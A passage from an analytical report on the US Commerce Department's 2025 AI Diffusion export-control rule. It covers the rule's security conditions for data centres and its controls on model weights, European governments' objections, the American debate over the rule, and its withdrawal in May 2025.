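Other conditions applied to more than the data centre. An applicant, its parents and its subsidiaries had to comply, as if they were American, with US rules restricting investment in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies. An Indian conglomerate that wanted chips for one site in Mumbai would have had to apply a US investment policy to its entire business. It would also have had to report every shareholder from a third-tier country, however small the stake. BIS exempted investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only in companies that traded mainly on a stock exchange in a first-tier country.

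BIS also required procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but didn't specify seizure by whom. Read literally, this includes seizure by the host country's police or courts, so an operator might have had to choose between keeping its promise to the US government and obeying a lawful local order.

### How BIS would know

The operator had to monitor its own compliance, tell BIS if it stopped meeting any requirement, and keep records for five years. BIS could inspect the records and the site. The operator also had to file two kinds of report, each twice a year, under separate provisions. By 15 January and 15 July, it had to list the chips it had received and, if it was a national user, its current customers. By 1 February and 1 August, it had to account for the chips of its whole corporate group, including those it had lost, resold or moved.

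BIS could also compare these reports with the export details that sellers file with the US government. The Census Bureau created separate codes, C76 and C77, for shipments to the two kinds of user, as it announced in *New BIS License Types C76*. If sellers had filed shipments of 50,000 chips and the operator reported 45,000, officials would know to ask about the other 5,000.

A matching count still would not show that the chips were where the operator said. National applicants therefore had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, and BIS suggested ping times to nearby secure servers. A ping is a short message that a computer answers at once. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back in 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away:

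4 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 400 km

A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, provided the answer really comes from that chip. The test could rule out a server's move from São Paulo to Shenzhen, but could not easily rule out one across the strait from Singapore to Malaysia. BIS asked applicants only for an overview of their ability to run this test, and did not say how often to run it or who should see the results.

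Uses were the hardest thing to check. No validated user could train a model above the 10^26 threshold outside the first tier, or rent out computing power for that purpose to a company from outside it, without BIS's permission. But a national user with 320,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days:

10^26 ÷ (320,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 790,000 seconds

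By 2027 the chip ceiling would not have kept the largest training runs out of an approved middle-tier data centre, so the rule relied on the promise not to host them. Half-yearly chip counts would not have revealed a breach. BIS would have had to find it in the operator's logs or hear of it from someone.

Customer lists might have helped, but BIS had narrowed the requirement to provide them. The October 2024 version of the programme, published in the Federal Register, required a list from every applicant, but the January 2025 version required one only from national users. An American cloud company in Malaysia did not have to share its customer list unless BIS asked for records, while a Malaysian competitor had to submit its list twice a year.

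An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, be refused later licences and face penalties under US law. These threats are serious for a company that needs new chips every year, but they would do less to deter an operator that already had all the chips it wanted and no business in the United States.

### The control on model weights

BIS added the weights of advanced closed models to its control list under a new entry, 4E091. It argued that one theft could do permanent damage, because a thief who has the weights can copy them, send them anywhere, and more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

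The threshold of 10^26 operations included fine-tuning and any other later training. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how to count with a simple case. A layer with N weights performs N multiply-accumulate operations on each piece of training data, and another 2N while the training program adjusts the weights. Each of these counts as two operations, which makes 6N for each piece of data. Over D pieces of data:

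training operations = 6 × N × D

Language models train on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by using a large closed model to generate training data for another model. If more than 10% of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, BIS would count the operations used to produce that data. If the source model was closed, BIS would also count the operations used to train it. So a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a closed model trained with 8 × 10^25, would come to at least 1.2 × 10^26 and need a licence.

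When BIS exempted open weights, it knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights, including for safety research, outweighed the risks for the moment. People could also train a published model further, up to a limit, without losing the exemption. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations in the operative text and 2 × 10^25 in the explanatory part, with a higher, proportional limit for the largest models.

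The rule exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so the threshold for control rose as open models improved. If a developer anywhere, including in China, published weights as capable as those of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, closed models that took fewer operations would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. But the exemption also let foreign developers loosen a US export control by publishing good models.

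BIS also claimed jurisdiction over many model weights trained abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, it treated a data centre as a factory and its controlled chips as the factory's equipment. A large closed model that a French company trained in Paris on Nvidia chips would therefore fall under US rules.

A licence exception let the French company keep using its model much as before. It allowed companies based in the first tier to store controlled weights in any country outside the third tier if the building met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the security conditions, whether or not its operator was a validated user. An American developer could run its best model from an American-owned data centre in São Paulo, and Brazilians could use the model over the internet. But a Brazilian company could not receive the weights without a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. Even a Brazilian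 national user that had met every security condition could not store the weights at a site it both owned and operated.

To hold the model weights, a company needed both secure storage and an eligible nationality. But a permanent employee of a first-tier company could work with the weights without a separate BIS licence, whatever their nationality.

### What Washington asked of governments

A middle-tier government could raise its country's cap to as much as double, or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks. If the US government found the assurances adequate, BIS would add the country to a published list and apply the higher cap.

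A company could also start this process by stating in its licence application that it wanted more chips than the cap allowed and naming the foreign government officials whom BIS should contact.

The White House described a broader bargain, in which the arrangements would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States and build an international system of "shared values" on AI. BIS did not mention clean energy in the provisions on doubling the cap. It did not publish a model agreement or a test for adequate assurances, so a government could not tell beforehand whether it would have to pass an export control law, for example, or only promise to investigate smuggling.

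The duties on companies and governments differed as follows:

| | Validated operator | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 19 published paragraphs, with possible additions for national users | Open to negotiation, with no published text |
| Main subjects | Security, staff, suppliers, customers and location | Protection of chips, export controls and, according to the White House, clean energy |
| Benefit | Chips outside the country's cap | Up to double the cap, and possible national status for companies |
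| Consequence of a breach | Loss of status, refusal of licences, penalties under US law | None specified, but either side could end the arrangement |

A government that reached an arrangement with the United States would probably gain less from the doubled cap than from its companies being able to become national users. Doubling the cap added about 50,000 H100s, while a single national user could eventually have 320,000. Under paragraph 12 of the security conditions, a middle-tier company could become a national user only if its government had such an arrangement. Elsewhere, the rule provided only that BIS "may" seek assurances, and from the country where the data centre would be. If an Indian company were building in Malaysia, paragraph 12 would require an arrangement with India, while the other provision would have BIS seek any assurances from Malaysia.

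If paragraph 12 applied as written, a government that refused to sign an arrangement would have held back its own companies more than American ones. A US cloud company with universal status could still have put up to 7% of its computing power in the country, because BIS did not require an arrangement for this.

### What a recipient could ask for

Companies had little to bargain over, but universal users could count on a fixed list of conditions when they applied, and national users could count on a schedule of ceilings until the end of 2027. BIS also promised both groups that it would not stop them from running finished models for customers, or from renting out chips for that purpose, unless it placed equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States.

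BIS made governments no comparable promise. It wrote that it "may" raise a cap by "up to" 100%, so it could have granted a smaller increase or none. A higher cap would not have obliged anyone to sell the country chips. The country had no part in the yearly review of the limits, and BIS could change the rule without consulting anyone, because the law exempts export controls from the usual notice-and-comment requirement.

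Because Washington had not fixed the text of the arrangements, though, a government could have tried to add its own demands. It might have asked for the full 100% increase in its cap, a deadline for decisions on its companies' applications, or a route into the first tier. BIS could have agreed to a deadline without amending its regulation, but it would have needed an amendment to raise the cap by more than 100%.

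How much a government obtained would have depended on what it had to offer. Countries with spare electricity, land and capital had some leverage because American developers might need large clusters abroad, while Malta had much less. Gulf states later used their electricity, land and capital to negotiate separate deals.

The most valuable concession might have been protection against cancellation. If either side ended an arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of the national users that depended on it and stop universal users from operating in the country. A host that had spent years building power stations and transmission lines for these data centres would have had good reason to insist on a long notice period and continued supply for sites already in use.

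## How the countries outside the first tier responded, January to May 2025

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed concern about the limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". Virkkunen was responsible for technology policy and Šefčovič for trade. They wanted the EU to be able to buy advanced AI chips without limits, and argued that this would serve US economic and security interests. They had already told this to the Biden administration, which had a week left in office, and said they looked forward to working with its successor.

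The best-documented protests of the next four months also came from Europe. Governments complained that the rule divided the EU's market, ranked some allies below others, drove investors away and left their countries dependent on decisions in Washington. They also complained that the US had issued the rule without consulting them or giving reasons.

### One market in two tiers

BIS had put ten of the EU's 27 member states in the first tier and 17 in the middle tier, although goods move between them without customs checks. Members of the European Parliament raised the split in a question to the Commission, for debate on 11 February. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), they saw it as a significant challenge to the single market and a danger to the EU's common approach to AI.

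Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, asks whether a company that ordered chips in Germany and wanted to take them to Austria would have to apply for a licence there, since no customs officer would stop them at the border. Under the rule, the company sending the chips would have needed a licence from BIS, because moving them to Austria counts as a re-export under US law. This would have applied even to a Munich company moving its own servers to its Vienna office. If it sold them to an Austrian company without permission, it would also have broken the certificate it signed when it bought them.

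The objection was therefore sound. Austria would have had no reason to refuse the chips, but the German company could have faced US penalties for sending them. BIS left EU law unchanged but made it risky for companies to use a freedom that law gives them.

The split also affected computers that European countries share. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, an EU body, had commissioned nine supercomputers by January 2025. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) points out that five were in middle-tier countries (Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal). The undertaking planned three more in Greece, Poland and Hungary, which were in the middle tier too. A limit on Luxembourg's chips could affect a French researcher who used the machine there. The undertaking is headquartered in Luxembourg, so on a literal reading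 of the rule, BIS might have treated even its machines in Finland or Italy as belonging to a middle-tier buyer. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would collect information from member states and industry and then send its comments to Washington.

The White House had justified the rule on security grounds. The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025) quotes its warning that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. These are reasons to control chips that might reach China, but they do not explain how a company was supposed to comply at a border without checks.

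### Rank, and who had been consulted

Poland complained about its tier within two days. On 15 January Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, called the decision incomprehensible and said the United States should treat all EU countries equally. He told reporters that Washington did not understand "that it has a loyal ally". His ministry said nobody had consulted it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Jakub Wiśniewski, a deputy foreign minister, met the US ambassador the same day, and the American side promised further technical and political consultations, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025).

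Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, made the same point about loyalty on 16 January. He complained that Poland and the three Baltic states, which he named as some of NATO's biggest contributors, were all on "list number 2", and he called the decision neither reasonable nor acceptable (The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025)). His foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called it "completely thoughtless and harmful" (AFP's *Estonia, Lithuania slam US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025)).

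The Baltic foreign ministers were more restrained when they wrote together. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, they cited the paragraph that lists the first tier and said the decision could create artificial divisions in the single market and hold back their national AI industries. They offered to work on the problem with the Commission and the US administration.

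The middle tier was every country left over, so BIS had not formally ranked any country second. But Polish companies would have faced the same cap and paperwork as companies in Mongolia or Nigeria, the two countries named in Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025). The US think tank CEPA thought BIS had overlooked how closely Poland and the Baltic states were aligned with the United States.

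When BIS announced on 13 May that it was dropping the rule, it agreed that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*.

The complaint about consultation is harder to judge. The White House said it had spent ten months in discussions with foreign partners and others, while the Polish digital ministry said it had heard nothing. Both can be true if American officials mainly consulted the governments they planned to favour. After BIS published the list, governments could still comment until 15 May, like any company. Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, told a parliamentary committee on 6 February that the new administration would review the comments (Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025)).

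### Governments guessing at the criteria

Lithuania's economy minister, Lukas Savickas, asked on 15 January where his country had made mistakes in recent years. He said he would put the question to the US ambassador the next day and that Lithuania had to fix anything it could, according to LRT's *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025).

The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* that he too found the categories hard to understand, and asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow down Switzerland's development (Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*). When the interviewer asked whether Switzerland had originally been on the list of trusted countries and then lost its place, Parmelin avoided the question, according to the Swiss site Digitec.

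Poland was still waiting for an answer in March. Standerski said that month that the Biden administration had been unable to give a specific reason, Erling reported for Reuters.

People offered conflicting explanations for why countries were left out of the first tier. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases* blamed Portugal's closeness to China. Portugal's president had warmly received Xi Jinping in 2018, and the Chinese state held large stakes in Portuguese energy companies and a bank, although Portugal had in effect banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2023. But BIS also left out Lithuania, which had presented itself as anti-Chinese and cooperated with Taiwan. Juozas Olekas, deputy speaker of the Lithuanian parliament, concluded that the previous foreign minister had been too loud about China. LRT also mentions Baltic companies that had helped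 to re-export sanctioned goods to Russia. The head of a Lithuanian IT association thought the market might simply be too small, though that would not explain why Poland was left out.

The text of the rule supports this objection more clearly than it supports the others. BIS published two broad criteria but no assessment of any country. When asked in March why Portugal was not on the list, the US embassy in Lisbon replied, "We have nothing to share on this". It encouraged public and private organisations to send comments, so the Portuguese government had to argue against its exclusion without having seen the reasons for it.

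This also worked against BIS, which wanted other countries to tighten their protection against diversion. Savickas was offering to change Lithuanian policy, but he could not tell whether such protection was what Lithuania lacked. Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss association that promotes technological expertise in politics, thought Switzerland should offer the United States additional guarantees (Swissinfo's *US restricts Switzerland’s access to AI chips*), but she had no way of knowing which ones would help.

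### Whether the cap would have hurt

None of the three countries below was close to needing its full allocation of about 49,900 H100s for 2025 to 2027. The Polish figure comes from *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), by the Warsaw research institute PISM, and the other two come from Swissinfo and ECO News. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap, so the last column gives only a sense of scale.

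| Country | Advanced chips in use | Compared with the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | About 5,000, mostly in universities and research centres | 10% |
| Switzerland | 10,752 in the Alps supercomputer alone | 22% |
| Portugal | About 130 in its supercomputer, Deucalion | 0.3% |

A Portuguese computing director, Rui Oliveira, told ECO News that if anyone in Portugal bought even 1,000 H100s, it would be all over the media. In Lithuania, importers of AI chips said the controls would not affect them (Deveikis, 2025).

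Polish ministers differed on how much the cap mattered. In January, Standerski said that it would not halt Polish AI that year or the next but was a long-term problem (Notes from Poland (2025)). In May, after BIS had dropped the rule, the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told an interviewer that Poland's quota had been five times what it needed and called the affair "a storm in a teacup". He said the existence of categories was what had annoyed Poland. Poland may therefore have cared more about its rank than about the chips.

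The long-term worry was still reasonable. According to Davies, Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, almost ten times what BIS would license to an ordinary middle-tier country over three years. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that such countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", which is close to what BIS intended.

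In Switzerland, CH++ estimated the cap at only 16,500 chips, because it counted newer and more powerful ones:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 16,500 ≈ 47,900 TPP per chip

That is about three H100s' worth of computing power per chip. The association thought Switzerland's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of the total. The White House expected universities to buy mostly under the small-order exception, but a machine like Alps needs more than six times as many chips as the exception allowed in a year. Replacing Alps would have required a licence and about a fifth of the national allocation.

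### The investment Portugal lost

In late April or early May 2025, the Spanish property company Merlin cut a data centre it was building near Lisbon to a third of its planned size. Its chief executive, Ismael Clemente, told shareholders that the company had taken 72 megawatts from Portugal and added 78 in Madrid, according to ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025). Merlin gave the US rule as its reason (The Portugal News, 2025).

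The numbers make this explanation believable. A server with H100s uses roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so the capacity that Merlin moved could have powered about 55,000 of them:

72,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 55,000

If Merlin's tenants had filled the space with such chips without special approval from BIS, this project alone would have used up Portugal's whole allocation. In Spain, a tenant based in the first tier would only have needed to sign a certificate. A summary of Merlin's investor call on the website Alpha Spread attributes the shift to the US rule, but Merlin may have had other reasons too, since the summary says it was also acquiring two new sites in Madrid.

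BIS never refused Portugal any chips, and it abandoned the rule about two weeks later. Merlin's decision shows that a supplier can redirect investment just by announcing a condition, because developers have to choose sites years before the chips arrive.

Portugal also feared losing a much larger project. The Commission planned to support at least five "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, and one of its officials told ECO News that access to chips was a practical consideration for any such site. ECO News overstated the obstacle when it wrote that Portugal could not buy more than 50,000 processors. A Portuguese company could have installed far more with national validated status. Unlike a Spanish bidder, though, it would first have had to meet BIS's security conditions, and would probably have needed its government to reach an arrangement with Washington.

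Oliveira worried about how Portugal would look, saying that people would ask why it was a different colour from all its neighbours on a map of Europe.

The White House responded to such concerns by saying that most orders would be small enough to need no licence, and that large operators could apply for validated status. This was a fair answer for a hospital or a small company, but less useful to a developer like Merlin, which had to choose between Lisbon and Madrid before it knew whether BIS would approve its tenants.

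### Depending on Washington

Concern about dependence extended to the first tier. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, told Science|Business that his own country, Germany, should worry too, because the Trump administration might extend the restrictions. He added that already having chips was little protection, since an AI factory would be outdated within three years and need new chips.

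In Switzerland, Maria Grazia Giuffreda of the national supercomputing centre said that its Alps supercomputer had enough chips for now but that limits might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had published no limits for those years. Marcel Salathé of the technical university EPFL said it was impossible to plan for the next five years without knowing whether a supplier could fill the orders.

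The rule gave them good grounds for concern, because BIS could change its terms without consulting anyone and guaranteed no country a minimum supply.

Some people expected Washington to use this dependence for other purposes. Matthew Eitel, of CEPA, told Davies that Trump might refuse to raise a country's cap unless that country met NATO's spending commitments and supported peacekeeping in Ukraine. Antonia Hmaidi, of the German think tank Merics, doubted that Trump could use chips to win concessions on technology regulation, because officials in his own administration would object to bargaining with national security, and she thought tariffs would be easier to use. BIS abandoned the rule before either prediction was tested.

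A later case involved AI models instead of chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. No European minister had predicted this in 2025, but it is the kind of event that Hoos and Salathé had in mind.

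### What governments did besides protest

Most of the documented activity was lobbying for a better position. Gawkowski raised the rule with Vice President JD Vance at the Paris AI summit in February, and Sikorski raised it with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. By March, Standerski thought Poland had a big chance of reaching the first tier. The Portuguese government sent Washington its counter-arguments. Switzerland's economic secretariat confirmed in April that it had hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help the country gain full access to AI chips (Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*). The lobbying would cost half a million francs, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips*.

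None of these governments is on record as asking for the doubled cap that BIS offered in return for assurances. They had little reason to ask while they were using a fraction of the ordinary cap and hoped to have it removed. A doubled cap would also have left them in the middle tier, which they objected to.

In May 2025 the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) announced that Latvia and the other EU members had added AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their export control list. The ministry mentioned the planned US limits on Nvidia chips and said the EU's stricter controls would promote trust between transatlantic partners. This looks like a success for BIS, whose first criterion for partners was preventing diversion.

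The rule was probably not the main cause, though. The same ministry traced the effort to 2022. The law firm Hogan Lovells attributes it to Russia, which since invading Ukraine had been vetoing updates to the common list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Several EU countries had already adopted national lists, and the US rule gave them at most one more reason to continue.

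Most plans for domestic computing power also predated the rule. Poland had announced an investment of 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI in November 2024, including a Polish language model, and Gawkowski had promised the country's first AI factory days before BIS published the rule. On 6 February, after the rule's publication, the digital ministry announced a project to attract chip investors and increase Poland's technological sovereignty, but chip factories take years to build. Philippe Notton, whose company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, called the US controls "very good news" for his sector because he hoped they would persuade politicians to invest in it.

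A turn to Chinese chips by middle-tier countries remained a prediction. Polish industry experts warned of it in January, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Davies thought some countries might do so eventually, but probably not soon, because most buyers would still prefer Nvidia's more powerful chips. The European ministers quoted here did not threaten to buy from China, which would have made little sense for a country seeking promotion to the first tier.

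### China and the rest of the middle tier

A Chinese ministry said China "firmly opposes" the US restrictions, according to a headline accompanying Xinhua's *EU officials express concern over US restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025). The rule made less difference to a company in China than to one in Poland, because BIS had been refusing most sales of these chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, China stood to lose indirect access, through chips in third countries and rented computing power, but it might have gained as a supplier. Eitel thought the controls could end up speeding China's progress, and pointed out that Chinese start-ups were already producing competitive models with weaker chips.

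The European protests are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the middle tier. The Commission was speaking for 17 of its roughly 150 countries, and many of the others would have seen the rule from a different starting point:

| Country | Large purchases of H100s before the rule | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, Brazil, Malaysia | No licence | Licence, and a national cap |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Licence, presumption of approval | A national cap, but a published route to validated status with fixed ceilings |
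| China | Licence, presumption of denial | Very little for direct purchases |

The Gulf states had less to lose than Poland, and they had the land, electricity and money to use validated status, so a deal with Washington could have left them better off.

Some countries also had stronger grounds than others to complain about their tier. Israel could have made a similar case to Poland's, and PISM found Israel's absence from the first tier as questionable as Switzerland's. Singapore could point to its close security ties with the United States. India avoids formal alliances, so it could hardly complain that Washington had failed to recognise a loyal ally. It had more reason to object to the principle that a foreign government should decide how much computing power it could have.

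A government could be unhappy with the rule and still say little in public. Two Portuguese ministries did not comment when ECO News asked them at the rule's release and again later, though the government was arguing its case to Washington in the meantime.

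## The argument in the United States and the withdrawal of the rule

While governments in the middle tier lobbied for better treatment, Americans argued over whether to keep the rule. The Trump administration took office a week after BIS announced the rule and had until the compliance date, 15 May 2025, to decide. Nearly everyone who tried to influence that decision agreed that China should not get advanced chips, but they disagreed about whether limits on exports to Poland, India or Brazil would help.

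### The case for worldwide limits

Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department wrote the rule, said it would help build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" without stifling innovation (Fox Business, *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*). In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes computing power as leverage that the United States could use to shape how AI spreads, with data-centre companies from first-tier countries in the lead. A middle-tier country that wanted a very large data centre could most easily get one by hosting such a company, which would already have accepted US security conditions.

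The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* adds that the rule gave middle-tier companies a reason to cut ties with Chinese technology, since they had to do so to qualify for more chips.

The AI developer Anthropic asked the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, argued that Chinese buyers were setting up shell companies in third countries faster than the United States could list them. A worldwide licence requirement would catch these companies wherever they appeared.

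Anthropic's examples of smuggling vary in quality. In one, smugglers sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company:

$12,000,000 ÷ 53,000 chips ≈ $226 per chip

An H100 costs about a hundred times as much, so few of these can have been data-centre AI chips. A more relevant example is a fraud case in Singapore involving $390 million of servers, which Anthropic says were meant for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At $25,000 per chip, that sum would buy at most 15,600 H100s, about nine times what the rule let one middle-tier buyer order in a year without a licence.

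Anthropic also wanted data centres built in America. It noted that the US share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and warned that the US share of AI infrastructure could also fall because other countries were offering large subsidies. Chips and electrical grid equipment were scarce, so any sent to sites abroad were unavailable to American ones. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, because limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for American developers like itself.

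Finally, Anthropic opposed even a short pause while officials revised the rule, because it expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027. It predicted that Chinese companies would use any delay to stockpile chips, as they had with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. They ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the Trump administration restricted sales in April 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the same warning about pauses, though it acknowledged that the rule's complexity had worried partner countries (CNAS 2025).

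### The case against

Oracle, which sells cloud computing, attacked the rule before BIS had published it. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI systems to China (Glueck, 2024). On 5 January, he wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US companies by 80% (Glueck, 2025).

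Glueck showed no calculation for this figure and cited only a newspaper article. The figure is close to the middle tier's share of the world's countries (152 of 193, or 79%), but those countries did not buy 79% of the chips, and the rule did not stop them from buying.

Glueck's argument about scale was better. Most AI chips in commercial data centres do ordinary work, such as detecting bank fraud or recommending films. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses so much electricity that its owner cannot hide it, so Glueck thought the government should find out who runs such sites and for which customers, and leave other sites alone. He also argued that nobody could divert large numbers of chips from an American cloud provider without being caught. That is probably true, but in the Singapore case a buyer had taken the servers away, and an American cloud provider would not have been watching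 them.

Ned Finkle, a vice president at Nvidia, said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and was already harming American interests months before anyone had to comply. Nvidia gave no figures for the harm. It also complained that the rule covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers, but did not name a product.

Microsoft took a middle position in February. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, it asked the administration to keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers used AI, but to abolish the caps and the second tier. It complained that customers in places like Switzerland and India no longer trusted it to supply the computing power they would need in a few years. Microsoft said these customers would turn to China instead, and called the rule a "gift" to the Chinese AI industry.

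In April, seven Republican senators led by Pete Ricketts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before the May deadline (Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). They said that investments were stalling and that American companies might lose foreign partners for good. On 30 April, Representative McCormick (2025) and other House members also wrote to ask Lutnick to withdraw the rule, or at least to change its basic structure.

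### Whether the caps would have mattered

Both sides exaggerated how many buyers the caps would affect. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a largely sympathetic analysis of the rule, notes that a middle-tier country's whole cap was roughly 50,000 advanced chips and that most data centres contain far fewer. But it predicts that India would reach its cap quickly and recommends raising it.

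Microsoft's own figures suggest that it had room to grow. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. As a universal validated end user, it could have kept up to 7% of its computing power in Poland. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but 7% of the year's budget would be:

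0.07 × $80 billion = $5.6 billion

The Polish expansion was an eighth of that. Microsoft did not publish the share of its spending that went to the middle tier as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell how close it was to the 25% limit there.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) makes a stronger argument about the 7% limit. A company could use up most of its 25% in three countries. It would naturally choose large markets such as India and Brazil, and about 150 countries would compete for what a few approved companies had left. Brookings also expected those companies to use their close relations with BIS to keep out new competitors. But the argument leaves out the ordinary country allocation, which a smaller country could have used without attracting any approved company.

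The Carnegie Endowment also wanted to drop the 7% limit. It thought the security conditions and the 25% limit were enough, and that companies could decide how to divide their chips among countries. But it wanted stricter rules for small orders, because a company could create several shell organisations and have each order 1,700 H100s. Carnegie proposed a review threshold of about 300 H100s that would double each year for three years. Anthropic also wanted a lower threshold, since an order of 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million, would get no review. It left the new number to the government.

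The rule's supporters never agreed on how much the caps should restrict. The White House had said that the overwhelming majority of orders would go ahead without a licence, but Anthropic valued the caps because they would keep new data centres in the United States. Caps that affected few buyers could have kept much construction there only if they mainly restricted a small number of very large projects, which were also the ones that Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia most wanted to supply.

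### Whether China could have filled the gap

Critics relied on a comparison with 5G. Microsoft recalled how quickly Chinese companies had spread their mobile network equipment around the world a decade earlier. None of the critics estimated how many AI chips China could export.

Anthropic did offer some numbers on Chinese chips, comparing their speed on 16-bit arithmetic with their use of electricity:

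| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per second, per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

In five years Huawei had improved its efficiency by only 14%, and its newest chip did half as much work per watt as Nvidia's. The raw speed supports Anthropic's argument less, because the 910C performs 780 trillion operations per second, about 79% of an H100's computing power. That would satisfy many buyers who had enough electricity.

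China's bigger problem was producing enough chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips came out of the factory without defects, a share that had not improved. DeepSeek's founder had said a lack of high-end chips was his company's main constraint. If Chinese developers could not get enough chips, a Malaysian buyer would have been competing with them for Huawei's output.

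So the critics were probably wrong about 2025 and 2026, but they had a better case about the following decade, which was often the period they had in mind. Brookings expected countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in supply chains free of American technology, which would take many years. The Foundation for American Innovation supported the rule, but it also thought the American advantage would not last.

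The one documented case of lost investment does not support the critics on this point either. When the developer Merlin moved capacity from Lisbon to Madrid, Portugal lost the investment, but Nvidia could still sell the same chips in Spain.

### Security or delay

Anthropic's best evidence that chip controls slow China down came from the research group Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year, and Chinese developers about threefold. If those rates held for three years, the gap would grow by a factor of almost five:

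(5 ÷ 3)^3 ≈ 4.6

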